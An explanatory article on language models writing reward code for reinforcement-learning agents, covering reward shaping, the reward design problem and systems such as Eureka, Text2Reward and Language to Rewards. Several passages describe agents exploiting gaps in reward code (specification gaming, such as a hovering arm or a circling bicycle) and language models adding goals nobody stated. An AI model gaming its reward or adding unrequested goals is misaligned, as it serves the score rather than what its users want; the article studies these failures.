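# Language models that write reward functions for reinforcement-learning agents

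## What a reward function does and why a language model is asked to write it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Engineers use it to train robots, game players and other controllers, mostly in simulation. For most of the field's history, engineers also wrote the rule that calculates the reward, a task that takes patience. Since 2023, several research groups have had a language model write it instead. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that can also write computer code. A person describes the task in a sentence or a paragraph (the instruction), and the language model (the writing model) turns the instruction into a short program that uses the variables of a simulator or game (the reward code). An agent then trains on the reward code and learns whatever behavior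 scores highly.

The language model turns a person's description of what they want into code, and the agent learns its behaviour from that code. At either step, the result can differ from what the person wanted.

### States, actions and return

At each time step the agent observes the state of its world, which for a robot arm might be its joint angles and the positions of nearby objects, and picks an action, such as a set of motor commands. The policy is the controller that maps what the agent observes to what it does, and training consists of changing the policy. The reward function takes the step the agent has just made and returns one number. Adding up those numbers over a run, with later ones counting for less, gives the discounted return:

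G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

Two training algorithms are common in this literature. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) runs the current policy for a while, then makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, while limiting how much the policy can change in one update. SAC (soft actor-critic) learns from stored experience which actions lead to high return, and adds a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied. Both algorithms receive the reward values but not the instruction.

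Sutton and Barto's standard textbook proposes a "reward hypothesis", which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues point out in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) that, even if this is right, it leaves open how to find that reward. They give the example of a self-driving car that gets a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Each value looks reasonable, but a policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats staying parked. Anyone who would rather leave the car parked than accept one crash in ten trips has chosen the wrong values, and could miss the mistake when checking each value separately.

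### Sparse reward, dense reward and shaping

Suppose someone tells a robot arm to put a mug on a shelf. A sparse reward function returns 1 when the mug is on the shelf and 0 otherwise. This stays close to what the person asked for, but an untrained arm moving at random will almost never get the mug there, so it has almost nothing to learn from. A dense reward function gives rewards at many steps, such as a small reward for bringing the gripper near the mug, a larger one for lifting it, and more as the mug approaches the shelf. Adding intermediate rewards like these to make a task easier to learn is called reward shaping.

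Shaping can change the task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle that moves along a row of positions, where every move costs 1 and reaching the goal at the end earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still costs 1, so each round trip earns 1. Without discounting, the rider does better by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported a real case in 1998. Their agent, rewarded for driving towards a goal but not punished for driving away from it, rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. A lecture at Brown University (2024) describes a similar problem with a robot footballer, where the accumulated reward for getting to the ball can outweigh the reward for scoring.

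Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of shaping is immune to this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for a move from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A policy is then optimal under the shaped reward R + F exactly when it is optimal under the original R. In the bicycle example, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, shaping still adds 3 to the reward for a forward move, but it now subtracts 3 for a backward move. A round trip therefore loses 2, the same as without shaping.

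This works because the extra terms cancel. The agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving, so over a long run from a starting state s₀ the discounted sum of F approaches −Φ(s₀). The returns of all runs from s₀ therefore shift by the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change. Klassen's proof shows the same for individual actions. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in s by Φ(s), so the best action there is still the best. The values of any policy shift in the same way, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too, which matters because practical training seldom reaches the optimum. Without discounting, the theorem also requires a task that is certain to end. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later generalised *Policy invariance* by characterising the full set of reward changes that leave optimal policies unchanged.

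The guarantee protects only R, so if R is wrong, the shaped version is wrong in the same way. The theorem also doesn't supply Φ, and *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review not yet peer-reviewed, treats finding it as the real engineering problem. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the optimal value of each state, which is roughly what training is meant to find. Finally, the theorem covers rewards for a change in potential, whereas much shaping rewards its current level. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* calls the second kind direct, since it returns the value of Φ at each step, while the potential-based kind returns the improvement in Φ. An arm that holds the mug one centimetre from the shelf keeps collecting a direct reward for as long as it hovers, but gets almost no potential-based reward. The theorem therefore doesn't cover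 the sample reward code for a robot hand in *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which scores at every step how close an object is to its target orientation.

### The reward design problem

If a useful reward function may differ from a plain statement of the task, something else has to say whether it was useful. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, supplied the framework, with evolution as their model. In the version that Ma and colleagues use for reward code, the reward design problem has four parts: a world M (its states, its actions and how actions change states), a space of possible reward functions, a learning algorithm A that turns a reward function into a trained policy, and a fitness function F that scores policies. (This F has nothing to do with the shaping term above; the literature happens to use the letter for both.) The aim is to find the reward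 function R for which

F(A(R))

is as large as possible. Training sees R. Only the designer sees F, and only by training a policy and measuring it. The 2009 definition differs in two details: its fitness function scores the agent's whole history, learning included, and the designer wants the highest average over a range of environments.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis) describes the same split as one between the agent's goals and the designer's goals. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues) calls it the optimal reward problem. A designer may want the two sets of goals to differ because learners have limits, and a reward that makes up for those limits can produce more of what the designer wants than using the designer's own measure as the reward.

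The 2009 experiment shows this in a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after drinking it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. Fitness counts the steps on which the agent isn't hungry and ignores thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning one number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best assigned −0.05 to hungry and thirsty, −0.01 to hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 to fed but thirsty and 0.5 to fed and not thirsty. It therefore took thirst into account even though fitness didn't, and every reward function that beat the best of those based on fitness alone penalised thirst. The margin for error was small. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and some reward functions rewarded quenched thirst so much that the agent kept its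 thirst down and neglected to eat.

### Why people write bad ones

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners in 2023 and found that 92% had arrived at their most recent reward function by trial and error. Ma and colleagues cite the survey as finding that 89% considered their rewards suboptimal. The questionnaire responses suggest a slightly lower figure of 83%, since 4 of the 24 answered that they had seen no suboptimal behaviour after training. Seven respondents said they had caught an agent using a loophole and had changed the reward to close it.

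The same researchers then gave 30 people an hour each with Hungry-Thirsty and asked them to train the best agent they could. Of these participants, 53% submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task, so an agent that maximised it perfectly would not maximise eating. Most of these functions worked when food and water were in adjacent corners (83% of participants passed that test) but failed when they were in opposite ones. The participants were mostly doctoral and master's students and the study used a single toy world, so the percentage should not be generalised far, but reward functions that work in one arrangement and fail in another are probably a problem elsewhere too.

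One participant in a study by Booth and colleagues reasoned that being fed and not thirsty is best (1.0), that being hungry and thirsty is worst (−1.0), and that quenching thirst matters more than being fed, and so gave 0.3 to hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to fed but thirsty. These values rank the situations sensibly, but they reward the agent for staying at the water and drinking forever, because 0.3 at every step adds up and a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1.0 a step. The study found this kind of reasoning in 83% of participants. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate, although training maximises only the accumulated total. Nearly everyone (97%) also shaped the reward, even though every available algorithm could learn the task from the sparse version.

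Even a correct reward function may work with one learning algorithm and fail with another. For most pairs of algorithms that Booth and colleagues compared, a reward function's performance with one was a poor predictor of its performance with the other. A designer who adjusts a reward function until the agent's learning curve rises has therefore partly fitted it to the algorithm used in testing.

### From searching for numbers to writing code

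Automated reward design is older than language models. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, mention several earlier evolutionary searches, including one that used a genetic algorithm to look for shaping rewards. Their own experiment evaluated 54,000 reward functions in a world with two boxes of food. The best one rewarded the agent for opening boxes, even though opening a box doesn't by itself feed the agent. People had written the template for these functions beforehand, deciding that the reward would depend on hunger and the state of each box, and the search filled in the values. A search like this can't discover that a variable outside the template matters, and it makes no use of verbal descriptions of the task.

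In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) computed the reward from the user's objective stated in words, without writing a formula. Their prompt to GPT-3 had four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective (as a description or a few examples), a text account of the agent's latest behavior, and a question asking whether that behavior met the objective. A small parser converted the answer into a reward of 0 or 1. They tested the method on the Ultimatum Game, where one player accepts or rejects another's split of a sum of money, on two-player matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and on a negotiation task in which the user wanted a certain style of bargaining. Agents trained this way matched the user's objective more accurately than the baselines, by 35% on average. In a pilot with ten people, users rated the agent trained on their own objective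 as significantly better aligned than one trained on a different objective.

For the Ultimatum Game, a single example was enough if it came with an explanation. Without the explanation, the accuracy of the model's labels fell by about 32% on average. This is good evidence that the model was using the user's reasons, but it also means that the reward depended on how the user phrased them. The method also requires someone to write a parser by hand that turns behaviour into text, which is easy for a split of ten dollars and much harder for the motion of a robot hand. The model may also have to answer repeatedly during training. For some of their games, Kwon and colleagues reduced the work by querying GPT-3 in batches and storing the answers.

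Code avoids the repeated queries because the model writes a function once and the simulator runs it at every step. A person can also read the code. Three systems from 2023 took this approach. In Language to Rewards, the model sets the parameters of a reward interface that people have defined, while in Text2Reward and Eureka it writes the program freely. A model that writes freely also chooses which variables count and how they combine, a decision that Singh and colleagues had left to people. According to the 2026 review, this raises the risk from badly tuned weights to a program that expresses the wrong goal.

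### Four ways for behaviour to depart from the wish

Go back to the mug. The instruction is "put the mug on the shelf", and the person wants it standing upright.

- Misreading: the writing model takes the instruction to cover a mug in any position, and rewards one lying on its side.
- Coding error: the writing model's comments say "upright", but its code measures tilt about the wrong axis, and a mug on its side gets full marks.
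- Exploitation: the code rewards nearness to the shelf at every step and ends the run when the arm lets go, so the arm hovers with the mug until time runs out.
- A policy that learns something other than what the code rewards: the code is right, but the shelf stood on the left in every training run, and the policy has learned to carry mugs to the left.

A misreading and a coding error can both leave the mug lying on the shelf, so watching the arm won't show which one occurred. Comparing the code with the model's stated plan might. Even then the two can be hard to distinguish, because ordinary words rarely name a specific variable. The 2026 review gives the example of "keep the object stable", which a programmer could express as little change in orientation, steady contact force, little visible motion, or some mixture. If the model chooses poorly among these, there will sometimes be no fact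 that settles whether it misunderstood the phrase or failed to translate it into a computation.

Exploitation also needs a gap in the code. DeepMind (2020) calls it specification gaming and attributes it to the specification rather than the learning algorithm. It differs from a coding error mostly in when it is discovered. A careful reader can find a wrong axis before training, while the hovering arm tends to appear only after training has optimised for return. Some gaps stay hidden until deployment. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) describes a hypothetical robot whose reward depends on a terrain classifier. In deployment the robot meets lava, which was absent from the classifier's training data, so the reward is arbitrary and the robot may drive straight in.

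In the fourth kind of departure, the specification is not at fault. Booth and colleagues report a mild case, in which the policy fails to learn. One reward function in Hungry-Thirsty, correct at least in the easier layouts, gave a mean cumulative score of 232,055 with one algorithm (DDQN) and 107 with another (A2C). They had picked the pair for its extreme difference, so some of the gap was luck, but a smaller gap remained in a rerun of 30 trials.

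A rough way to tell this last kind from the other three is to score two runs with the reward code, one showing the behaviour the person wanted and one showing what the policy does. If the policy's run scores higher, training worked and the fault lies in the code or in the interpretation of the task behind it. If the wanted run scores higher, the code ranked the two correctly but the policy failed to learn the wanted behaviour. The test needs someone who can recognise the wanted behaviour and produce an example of it, which may be hard for a task like spinning a pen with a robot hand.

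## Stating the task and describing the environment to the model

Before writing any code, the language model receives the instruction and a description of the environment, which names the quantities the simulator tracks. The resulting reward function can be flawed if the instruction leaves something unspecified, or if the description lacks a variable for something the instruction states plainly.

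### Three kinds of description

In Eureka, Ma and colleagues give the model the simulator's source code with any existing reward function removed. In practice, a script trims the code to the part that computes what the agent observes, because longer prompts cost more and a whole file may not fit.

Environment code can still contain traces of the reward function after the function itself is removed. In Eureka's task of making a humanoid run as fast as possible, the observation code includes two variables, `potentials` and `prev_potentials`. They hold the negative distance to a target, divided by the length of a time step, for the current and previous steps. Their difference is the humanoid's speed toward the target, which is nearly what the task's fitness function measures. The model writing the reward still has to pick out these variables, but an engineer has already worked out the most important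 quantity.

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), an expert summarises the environment as a hierarchy of Python classes, with data types and comments. Each class groups the variables and functions that belong to one kind of thing, such as a robot or an object it handles. The prompt also lists helper functions, such as those for distances and rotations. One version of the prompt includes the stored instruction most similar to the new one, together with its reward code, as a solved example.

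The third kind of description gives the model less information. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) have a model write reward code for a racing game (this is a different Ma from the one behind Eureka). They argue that few complex environments come as one tidy file of code, so they give the model only a list of state and action variables, each with a name, a data type and a comment. The model has to rely on what it already knows about physics and racing for everything else, such as how a car behaves when it brakes in a corner.

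With source code, the model can check how the simulator calculates a quantity, including its sign and axis. With only a list of variables, it has to rely on their names and comments. The Gran Turismo researchers acknowledge in a footnote that they put effort into naming and commenting the variables properly before giving them to the model. This work takes skill, and some of it is reward design. Someone who comments a variable as "time spent off the legal track" has already told the model that leaving the track matters and roughly how to penalise it. The paper's claim that the system works from text instructions alone is therefore slightly overstated.

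### A wish needs a variable

Eureka's prompt forbids the model from using any input that isn't already a variable of the environment. The rule prevents crashes, since code that uses a missing variable won't run. It also limits the reward to what can be calculated from those variables.

Ma and colleagues used a second humanoid, from the MuJoCo physics simulator, whose description limits which rewards the model can write. The description is a table of 376 numbers that includes the torso's height and velocity, so the model could write a reward for running fast, and the result beat the official human-written reward (7.68 against 5.92 in forward velocity). But the simulator omits the torso's two horizontal coordinates by default, and without them the model can't write a reward for walking to a particular spot on the floor.

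How a variable represents an object also matters. Xie and colleagues compared their system with a version of Language to Rewards, whose ready-made reward terms treat an object as a single point. That version worked on only two of their tasks in ManiSkill2, a set of simulated manipulation problems. It did poorly on objects such as an office chair, which the simulator represents as a cloud of points on the surface, because a single point doesn't specify where a robot should push.

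When the description lacks a variable for some quantity, the model may substitute another. In *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024) give the model a fixed list of eleven observations, including the positions of the gripper and the object, the distance between them, and the object's distance from a goal. The list has no entry for alignment, but their sample reward code for opening a drawer contains an "alignment reward". This term measures the distance to the handle, which the next line also rewards as "approach". The model could have calculated alignment from the two poses instead. The code runs without errors, and anyone who reads only the names of the terms will think that it rewards alignment.

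The same sample shows how a variable's name can imply an interpretation of the task. The model bases the reward for pulling on how close the handle is to a goal position, because the list includes `distance_to_goal` but not how far the drawer is open. How far the drawer should open therefore depends on where somebody placed the goal.

Some goals don't correspond to any variable in an environment description. The Gran Turismo instruction asks for an agent that wins while "maintaining good sportsmanship", which the researchers left vague on purpose to avoid steering the model. They scored the result using time in contact with other cars and time off the course, which are sensible proxies, although a driver could avoid all contact and still be a bad sport.

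### Which way up, and how far

Text2Reward has the best-known case of an ambiguous instruction. Xie and colleagues asked for reward code that would make the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, lie down. The trained policy did lie down, but with the wrong side up for the user's taste. After watching the video, the user replied that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up", the model rewrote the code, and the next policy satisfied the user. (Out of context the correction is about as ambiguous as the instruction.)

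This is a single demonstration, and the "user" was one of the researchers. In another test in the same paper, the researchers watched 100 rollouts of the lie-down task and counted 98% as successes. Either that policy happened to land the preferred way up, or the researchers accepted both orientations. A success rate for this task means little unless the criteria specify which way up counts.

Xie and colleagues add two hypothetical examples. A person who asks a robot to open a cabinet may not mention that it should pull the handle rather than the edge of the door, although pulling the edge is more likely to damage the furniture. In the second example, "clean up the desk" is harder to learn from than an instruction to pick up the items and put them in the drawer below. They describe the two desk instructions as having the same intent, which seems doubtful, since many people would want a cup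 on the desk to go to the kitchen.

In the self-alignment method of Zeng and colleagues, the model writes reward code with adjustable weights and then ranks recorded runs from best to worst, and an algorithm refits the weights to agree with the ranking. Given the task "open the cabinet drawer", the model treated "open" as a yes-or-no state rather than a matter of degree. Three runs had pulled the drawer out by 0.0088, 0.0510 and 0.0651 on the simulator's scale. The model placed all three in the pulling stage and ranked the least open drawer first, because in that run the gripper was closest to the drawer and best aligned with it. Weights fitted to this ranking would favour an arm that stays aligned at the handle over one that pulls the drawer further open.

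Zeng and colleagues explain that people assume pulling a drawer further is better, while the model interprets the words more literally. Adding "as much as possible" to the task description helped, and five of their nine evaluation tasks include that phrase. Their ranking prompt also includes a worked example in which the drawer pulled further ranks higher. The main results therefore measure the method's performance after someone has found and fixed this ambiguity.

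Whether the model misread anything is also debatable. One of Eureka's tasks, "To open the cabinet door", treats "open" as a yes-or-no state: its fitness function returns 1 if the opening exceeds 0.39 and 0 otherwise. The word allows both readings, so the person who writes the instruction has to choose between them.

### When the text contradicts the score

Eureka takes its task descriptions from the benchmarks' own documentation where possible, and some of them are wrong. The description for DoorCloseOutward is of opening a closed door, but the task's fitness function counts a success when `door_handle_dist` is below 0.5. The description for DoorOpenInward is of closing an open door, but success requires the same quantity to be above 0.5. If `door_handle_dist` measures the gap between the handles of a double door, as the name suggests, both descriptions are the opposite of what the fitness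 functions count as success.

*Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless reports a success rate of 0.96 for Eureka on the first of these. Perhaps the writing model relied on the task's name, which also appears in the text. Or perhaps it wrote some candidates that closed the door and some that opened it, and the search kept whichever scored well. Either way, the high score doesn't show that the instruction was right. When a fitness function selects the winning candidate, it can override the instruction without anyone noticing.

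Heng and colleagues treat such conflicts as a general risk, since one person describes the task and another writes the success code. They give both, along with the environment, to a second language model, which rewrites the description to fit a template. The template covers the robots and objects involved, the goal state of each object, the initial conditions, and what may happen after the goal is reached. The model that writes the reward function receives the new description but not the success code.

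On its own, this step improved results only marginally in a test on four tasks. If a task has no success code, the second model writes that too. This is convenient, but it removes a safeguard, because if that model misread the task, the same error would appear in both the description and the score. The procedure also has no step in which the user confirms that the rewritten task is the one they meant.

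### Recovering a missing word from a demonstration

A person who tells a robot arm carrying coffee to "stay away" may mean from the laptop, the table or themselves. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a demonstration to infer what the person left out. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward function from examples of good behaviour. The reward function in this paper is a neural network rather than code, but instructions for writing reward code can be ambiguous in the same way.

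A person guides a robot arm along a path and adds a short instruction. A language model (GPT-5) receives both, plus the shortest path between the same two end points, and has to explain why the two paths differ. For example, if the demonstrated path bends around a laptop, the model rewrites the instruction as "stay away from the laptop". If several explanations fit, the model returns all of them.

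A second model (GPT-4o) then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for the clarified instruction. The result is a mask m, with mⱼ = 1 if number j is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Training adds a penalty to the usual objective:

L_mask = E [ Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · | r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ) | ]

r(s | ℓ) is the reward for state s under instruction ℓ, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with random noise added to number j. The penalty grows when noise in a supposedly irrelevant number changes the reward. This discourages the network from learning coincidences in the demonstrations, such as the person's arm also curving past the table.

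Hwang and colleagues tested the clarification step on six simple preferences (close to or away from the table, the laptop or the human). They left out either the object ("stay close") or the relation ("table"). The model's answers included the right instruction 76.4% of the time, while a single guess would be right a third of the time when the object was missing and half the time when the relation was missing. Clarification raised the precision of the masks from 0.531 to 0.705, so they included fewer irrelevant numbers. Recall, the share of relevant numbers that the mask includes, fell slightly from 0.910 to 0.882, although the paper describes all the metrics as improved. With clarified instructions, the full method chose the better of two paths 21.4% more often than a baseline that used the vague instruction without masks. With clear instructions, it needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations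 than that baseline.

The test was fairly easy because only one preference was active at a time, a program generated the vague instructions, and the researchers used the most accurate of five rounds of clarification for training. They also ran the method on a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, but that experiment tested the masks and not the vague instructions.

Hwang and colleagues also tried setting the irrelevant numbers to zero outright. This worked with perfect masks but did badly with the language model's masks, probably because a wrongly deleted number could not be recovered. Reward code acts as the same strict kind of mask, because a variable that the writing model leaves out has no influence on the reward until someone revises the code, however much data the agent collects.

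### Goals the person never stated

Sometimes a person leaves out a whole goal because they believe it will be met anyway. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a banking chatbot to pay the rent. The user expects it to pay by credit card at the end of the month, but it pays immediately from the current account, which triggers overdraft fees.

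Under one strict definition, a stated goal is misaligned with the true goal if some sequence of actions achieves everything stated but not everything wanted. By that standard, "put the mug on the shelf" is misaligned for anyone who wants the mug upright, and it is hard to think of a short instruction that would meet it.

Their experiment uses planning puzzles rather than reward code. A goal in these puzzles is a list of facts that must hold at the end, such as one block standing on another. They generated 500 puzzles in five domains and removed one to five goals from the robot's copy of each. They also gave the simulated person false beliefs about the starting situation and computed the plan that this person would expect the robot to follow. They then gave a language model the remaining goals, the person's beliefs and the expected plan, and asked it to list all the goals. The plan is a strong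 clue because every removed goal is true by the end of it, but other facts are also true by then, so the model has to tell goals from side effects.

No model asked a question without being told to. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, found 75% of the hidden goals in a domain about planetary rovers, but its full list was correct in only 52% of those puzzles, and it did worse in other domains. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to ask questions first, and another language model that knew the true goals answered as the person. The table shows the percentage of puzzles with a fully correct list when the final question was worded the same way.

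| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after asking | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking questions helped Gemma a lot in one domain and made Qwen worse in four out of five. The main reason seems to be that the models added goals the person didn't have. On average, Gemma did this in 17% of its answers without asking questions and 33% after asking, while Qwen went from 11% to 36%. The third model, Mistral, added such goals to 82% of its Blocksworld answers even before it asked anything.

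These results are odd because the simulated person often answered by listing the goals. It also made mistakes, such as saying there were no goals beyond those already listed when the model asking the questions had never seen the list. A real person would make different mistakes. Some puzzles also ran out of time, so the columns don't cover exactly the same puzzles, and the models were fairly small. The tendency to add goals is still worth remembering when reading reward code, where an extra goal would appear as a term that nobody asked for.

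### How much the wording matters

A direct test of wording would paraphrase the instruction while keeping the task and the simulator fixed, then compare the reward code and the trained policies. The evidence in these studies is less direct. The phrase "as much as possible" changed a ranking, and the template of Heng and colleagues had a small effect, but both also added information.

Sikes and Sreedharan come closest to testing wording alone, although they varied the question to the model rather than the person's instruction. They asked for the goals in two slightly different ways, with identical inputs. Without clarifying questions, the first wording gave more fully correct lists for both Gemma and Qwen in all five domains, sometimes by a wide margin (12% against 1% for Qwen in Satellite, 31% against 16% for Gemma in Driverlog). With clarifying questions, the second wording did better in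 six of the ten combinations of model and domain and tied in one. Wording therefore mattered, but the wording that worked better without clarifying questions did not reliably work better with them. Reward code may be less sensitive to wording, because many different programs can train the same behaviour, or more sensitive, because training magnifies small differences in the code.

### What to write, and whether the model should ask

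The documented failures suggest that a task description should name the object, give its final position and which way up it should be, and specify whether "open" means open past some point or fully open. The template of Heng and colleagues adds the starting conditions and what should happen afterwards. For the mug, the description might be "The mug starts on the table, possibly on its side. Stand it upright on the shelf, let go, and move the arm clear." Each added detail rules out a policy that "put the mug on the shelf" would allow.

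The next step is to check the instruction against the variables. Zeng and colleagues prompt the model to list its reward and penalty terms, and the observations each one needs, before it writes code. A person who cannot program can still check this list. If "upright" has no observation beside it, or only the mug's height, that person can spot the gap before training starts.

Asking the user to clarify an ambiguous task before training is attractive mainly because it saves time. A question about which side of the Ant should face up takes a few seconds. With Text2Reward, users discover an ambiguity only after a full round of training, when they watch the video. In Gran Turismo, a full training run takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStations, and even the shortened runs use a fifth of that training.

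Clarifying questions can't replace watching an agent act, because people often don't know what they want until they see something else. Ma and colleagues argue in the Gran Turismo paper that users refine their idea of a good agent by watching agents drive. A model also asks only about what it finds unclear, so one that treats "open" as a yes-or-no state is unlikely to ask how far. One way around this is to require several readings of every instruction, even those that seem clear. Hwang and colleagues already have their model return every clarification that fits the demonstration, and then train on all of them. A system could also show that list to the person, who would pick one.

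## Writing the first reward code

The language model can write a first reward function from the instruction and environment description in its prompt. Language to Rewards gives the model a ready-made interface, which can't express some tasks. Text2Reward and Eureka let it write free-form code, which can express more tasks but can also run without errors and still reward the wrong behavior.

### Filling in a form

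Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023), use a reward of fixed form:

R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Each rᵢ measures the gap between a quantity and its target ψᵢ. The function nᵢ turns the gap into a penalty that is lowest when the gap is zero, and the weight wᵢ can't be negative. For the height of a robot's body, r is the current height minus the target height, so the reward peaks when the two are equal. The researchers wrote a list of such terms for each robot and chose default weights that gave the terms roughly equal size. The model supplies the targets and can switch a term off by setting its weight to zero.

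GPT-4 does this in two steps, each with its own prompt. It first rewrites the instruction as a description of the motion by filling in a template with blanks for numbers and choices. It then turns the description into calls to a few functions that set the targets. To stand a four-legged robot upright on its back feet, for example, the code sets the torso's height to 0.65 metres and its pitch to 90 degrees, lifts the front feet and keeps the back feet on the floor. The height comes from the prompt, which gives this robot's upright height as about 0.65 metres.

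Yu and colleagues also tried going straight from the instruction to the function calls, which gave worse results on tasks that require some reasoning. For opening a drawer, the model often rewarded an open drawer but left out the term that brings the hand to the handle. In one sample for standing upright, the model wrote a comment about standing on two back feet, but on the next line it set the pitch to 0, which the prompt defines as level.

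Language to Rewards uses a planner instead of training a policy, so the person can watch the result almost immediately. The planner searches for a short sequence of actions that scores well, the robot starts on it, and the planner searches again from the new state. On 17 simulated tasks with the four-legged robot and an arm with a five-fingered hand, the system solved 90%, while a baseline in which the model calls ready-made skills such as walking solved 50%. The main comparison counts a task as solved if the best of several pieces of code solves it, so a single first draft would do less well. Each piece of code ran 50 times, which helps separate bad code from bad planning. On most tasks the planner nearly always succeeded when the reward was right, so a failure on those tasks suggests bad code.

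On a real robot arm, the system picked up an apple and a Rubik's cube in 7 of 10 attempts each, and opened a drawer in 8 of 10. For these runs, the researchers added their own reward term for slow, steady movement because the planner sometimes found manoeuvres that real hardware couldn't perform.

### Writing the program freely

Text2Reward gives GPT-4 more to write, but its prompt still contains a lot of advice. For manipulation tasks, Xie and colleagues list the usual parts of a reward function: the distance from gripper to object, the difference between the object's current and goal states, a penalty on large actions, and any other constraints the instruction implies. They recommend writing stages as nested if-else statements and ask the model to explain what the task means before writing the function.

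The effect of stages is visible in two of the printed functions for Lift Cube, in which an arm has to raise a cube by 0.2 metres. Without an example in the prompt, the model added everything together:

reward = −0.4 · (distance to cube) + 0.2 · (1 if grasped) − 0.4 · (distance from goal height)

The language model also subtracted a small penalty on the action and added a small bonus when the cube was above the goal height. When given an example, it wrote a reward function with stages. The arm earns up to 1 for approaching the cube and another 1 for grasping it. It can earn up to 1 more for the cube's height, but only while holding the cube. If the cube is high enough and the robot is still, the function returns 5 instead of the staged rewards.

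The system finds the most similar stored instruction by comparing lists of numbers that represent each instruction's meaning, and it excludes the code for the task itself. Xie and colleagues found that examples usually helped, mostly because the model picked up the staged format. On a few tasks, such as turning a faucet, the version without an example did better.

The model seems to copy numbers from the example as well as the format. In Pick Cube, where the arm carries the cube to a goal position, the code written with an example gives a reward of 2.25 for success and 0.25 for a grasp. The expert code for Lift Cube uses the same values, and even some variable names match. The Lift Cube code written with an example likewise has the 5 and the 1 of the expert code for Pick Cube. Probably each task served as the other's example and the model kept the numbers it had seen. Xie and colleagues interpret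 the Pick Cube result differently. The generated code resembles the expert's in structure but has different weights, which they take as a sign that language models can also tune such numbers.

The system runs the code the model writes. If the code crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again until the code runs. Xie and colleagues report that this loop cut the error rate from 10% to near zero. To see which errors occurred without the loop, they read 100 functions written without an example and 100 written with one.

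| Outcome | Without example | With example |
|---|---|---|
| Used another class's attribute | 6% | 4% |
| Used an attribute that doesn't exist | 3% | 2% |
| Syntax error or mismatched array shapes | 3% | 3% |
| Imported from the wrong package | 1% | 1% |
| Ran without error | 87% | 90% |

The original table labels the last row "Correct", but this means only that the code runs. A function that has a reversed sign or rewards the wrong object would also be in that row. The near-zero error rate therefore counts only crashes and doesn't measure how often the first draft rewards the right behaviour.

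### What a template leaves out

Every reward term in Language to Rewards has a target value at which the reward is highest. This suits "lift the cube to half a metre" but not "run as fast as possible", which has no target. Ma and colleagues built their own version of the system to compare with Eureka and gave it the running task with a simulated humanoid. The model had to supply a target and chose 3.6 for the torso's speed, so running any faster would have lowered the reward. The policy scored 0.0, on a scale where 0 is the result of training on the fitness function alone and 1 is the result of training on the human-written reward. The speed target may not fully explain the score, since the policy may never have got near 3.6.

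A template of summed terms also can't express a condition, such as "reward height only once the arm holds the cube". Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards can't change over time. When they had the robot put an apple in a drawer, a person divided the task into stages, giving separate instructions to open the drawer, put the apple in, let go and close the drawer.

Xie and colleagues tested how much conditions matter by removing every if-else statement from expert reward functions, leaving a plain sum. The sums did about as well as the code Text2Reward wrote without an example on three short tasks (Lift Cube, Pick Cube and Turn Faucet) and failed on three harder ones. The experts had presumably tuned their weights with the conditions in place, so a sum designed from scratch might have done better. Still, the result fits the concern that a plain sum may be enough for a planner that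 searches again at every step but gives too little guidance on what to do next to a policy that learns by trial and error.

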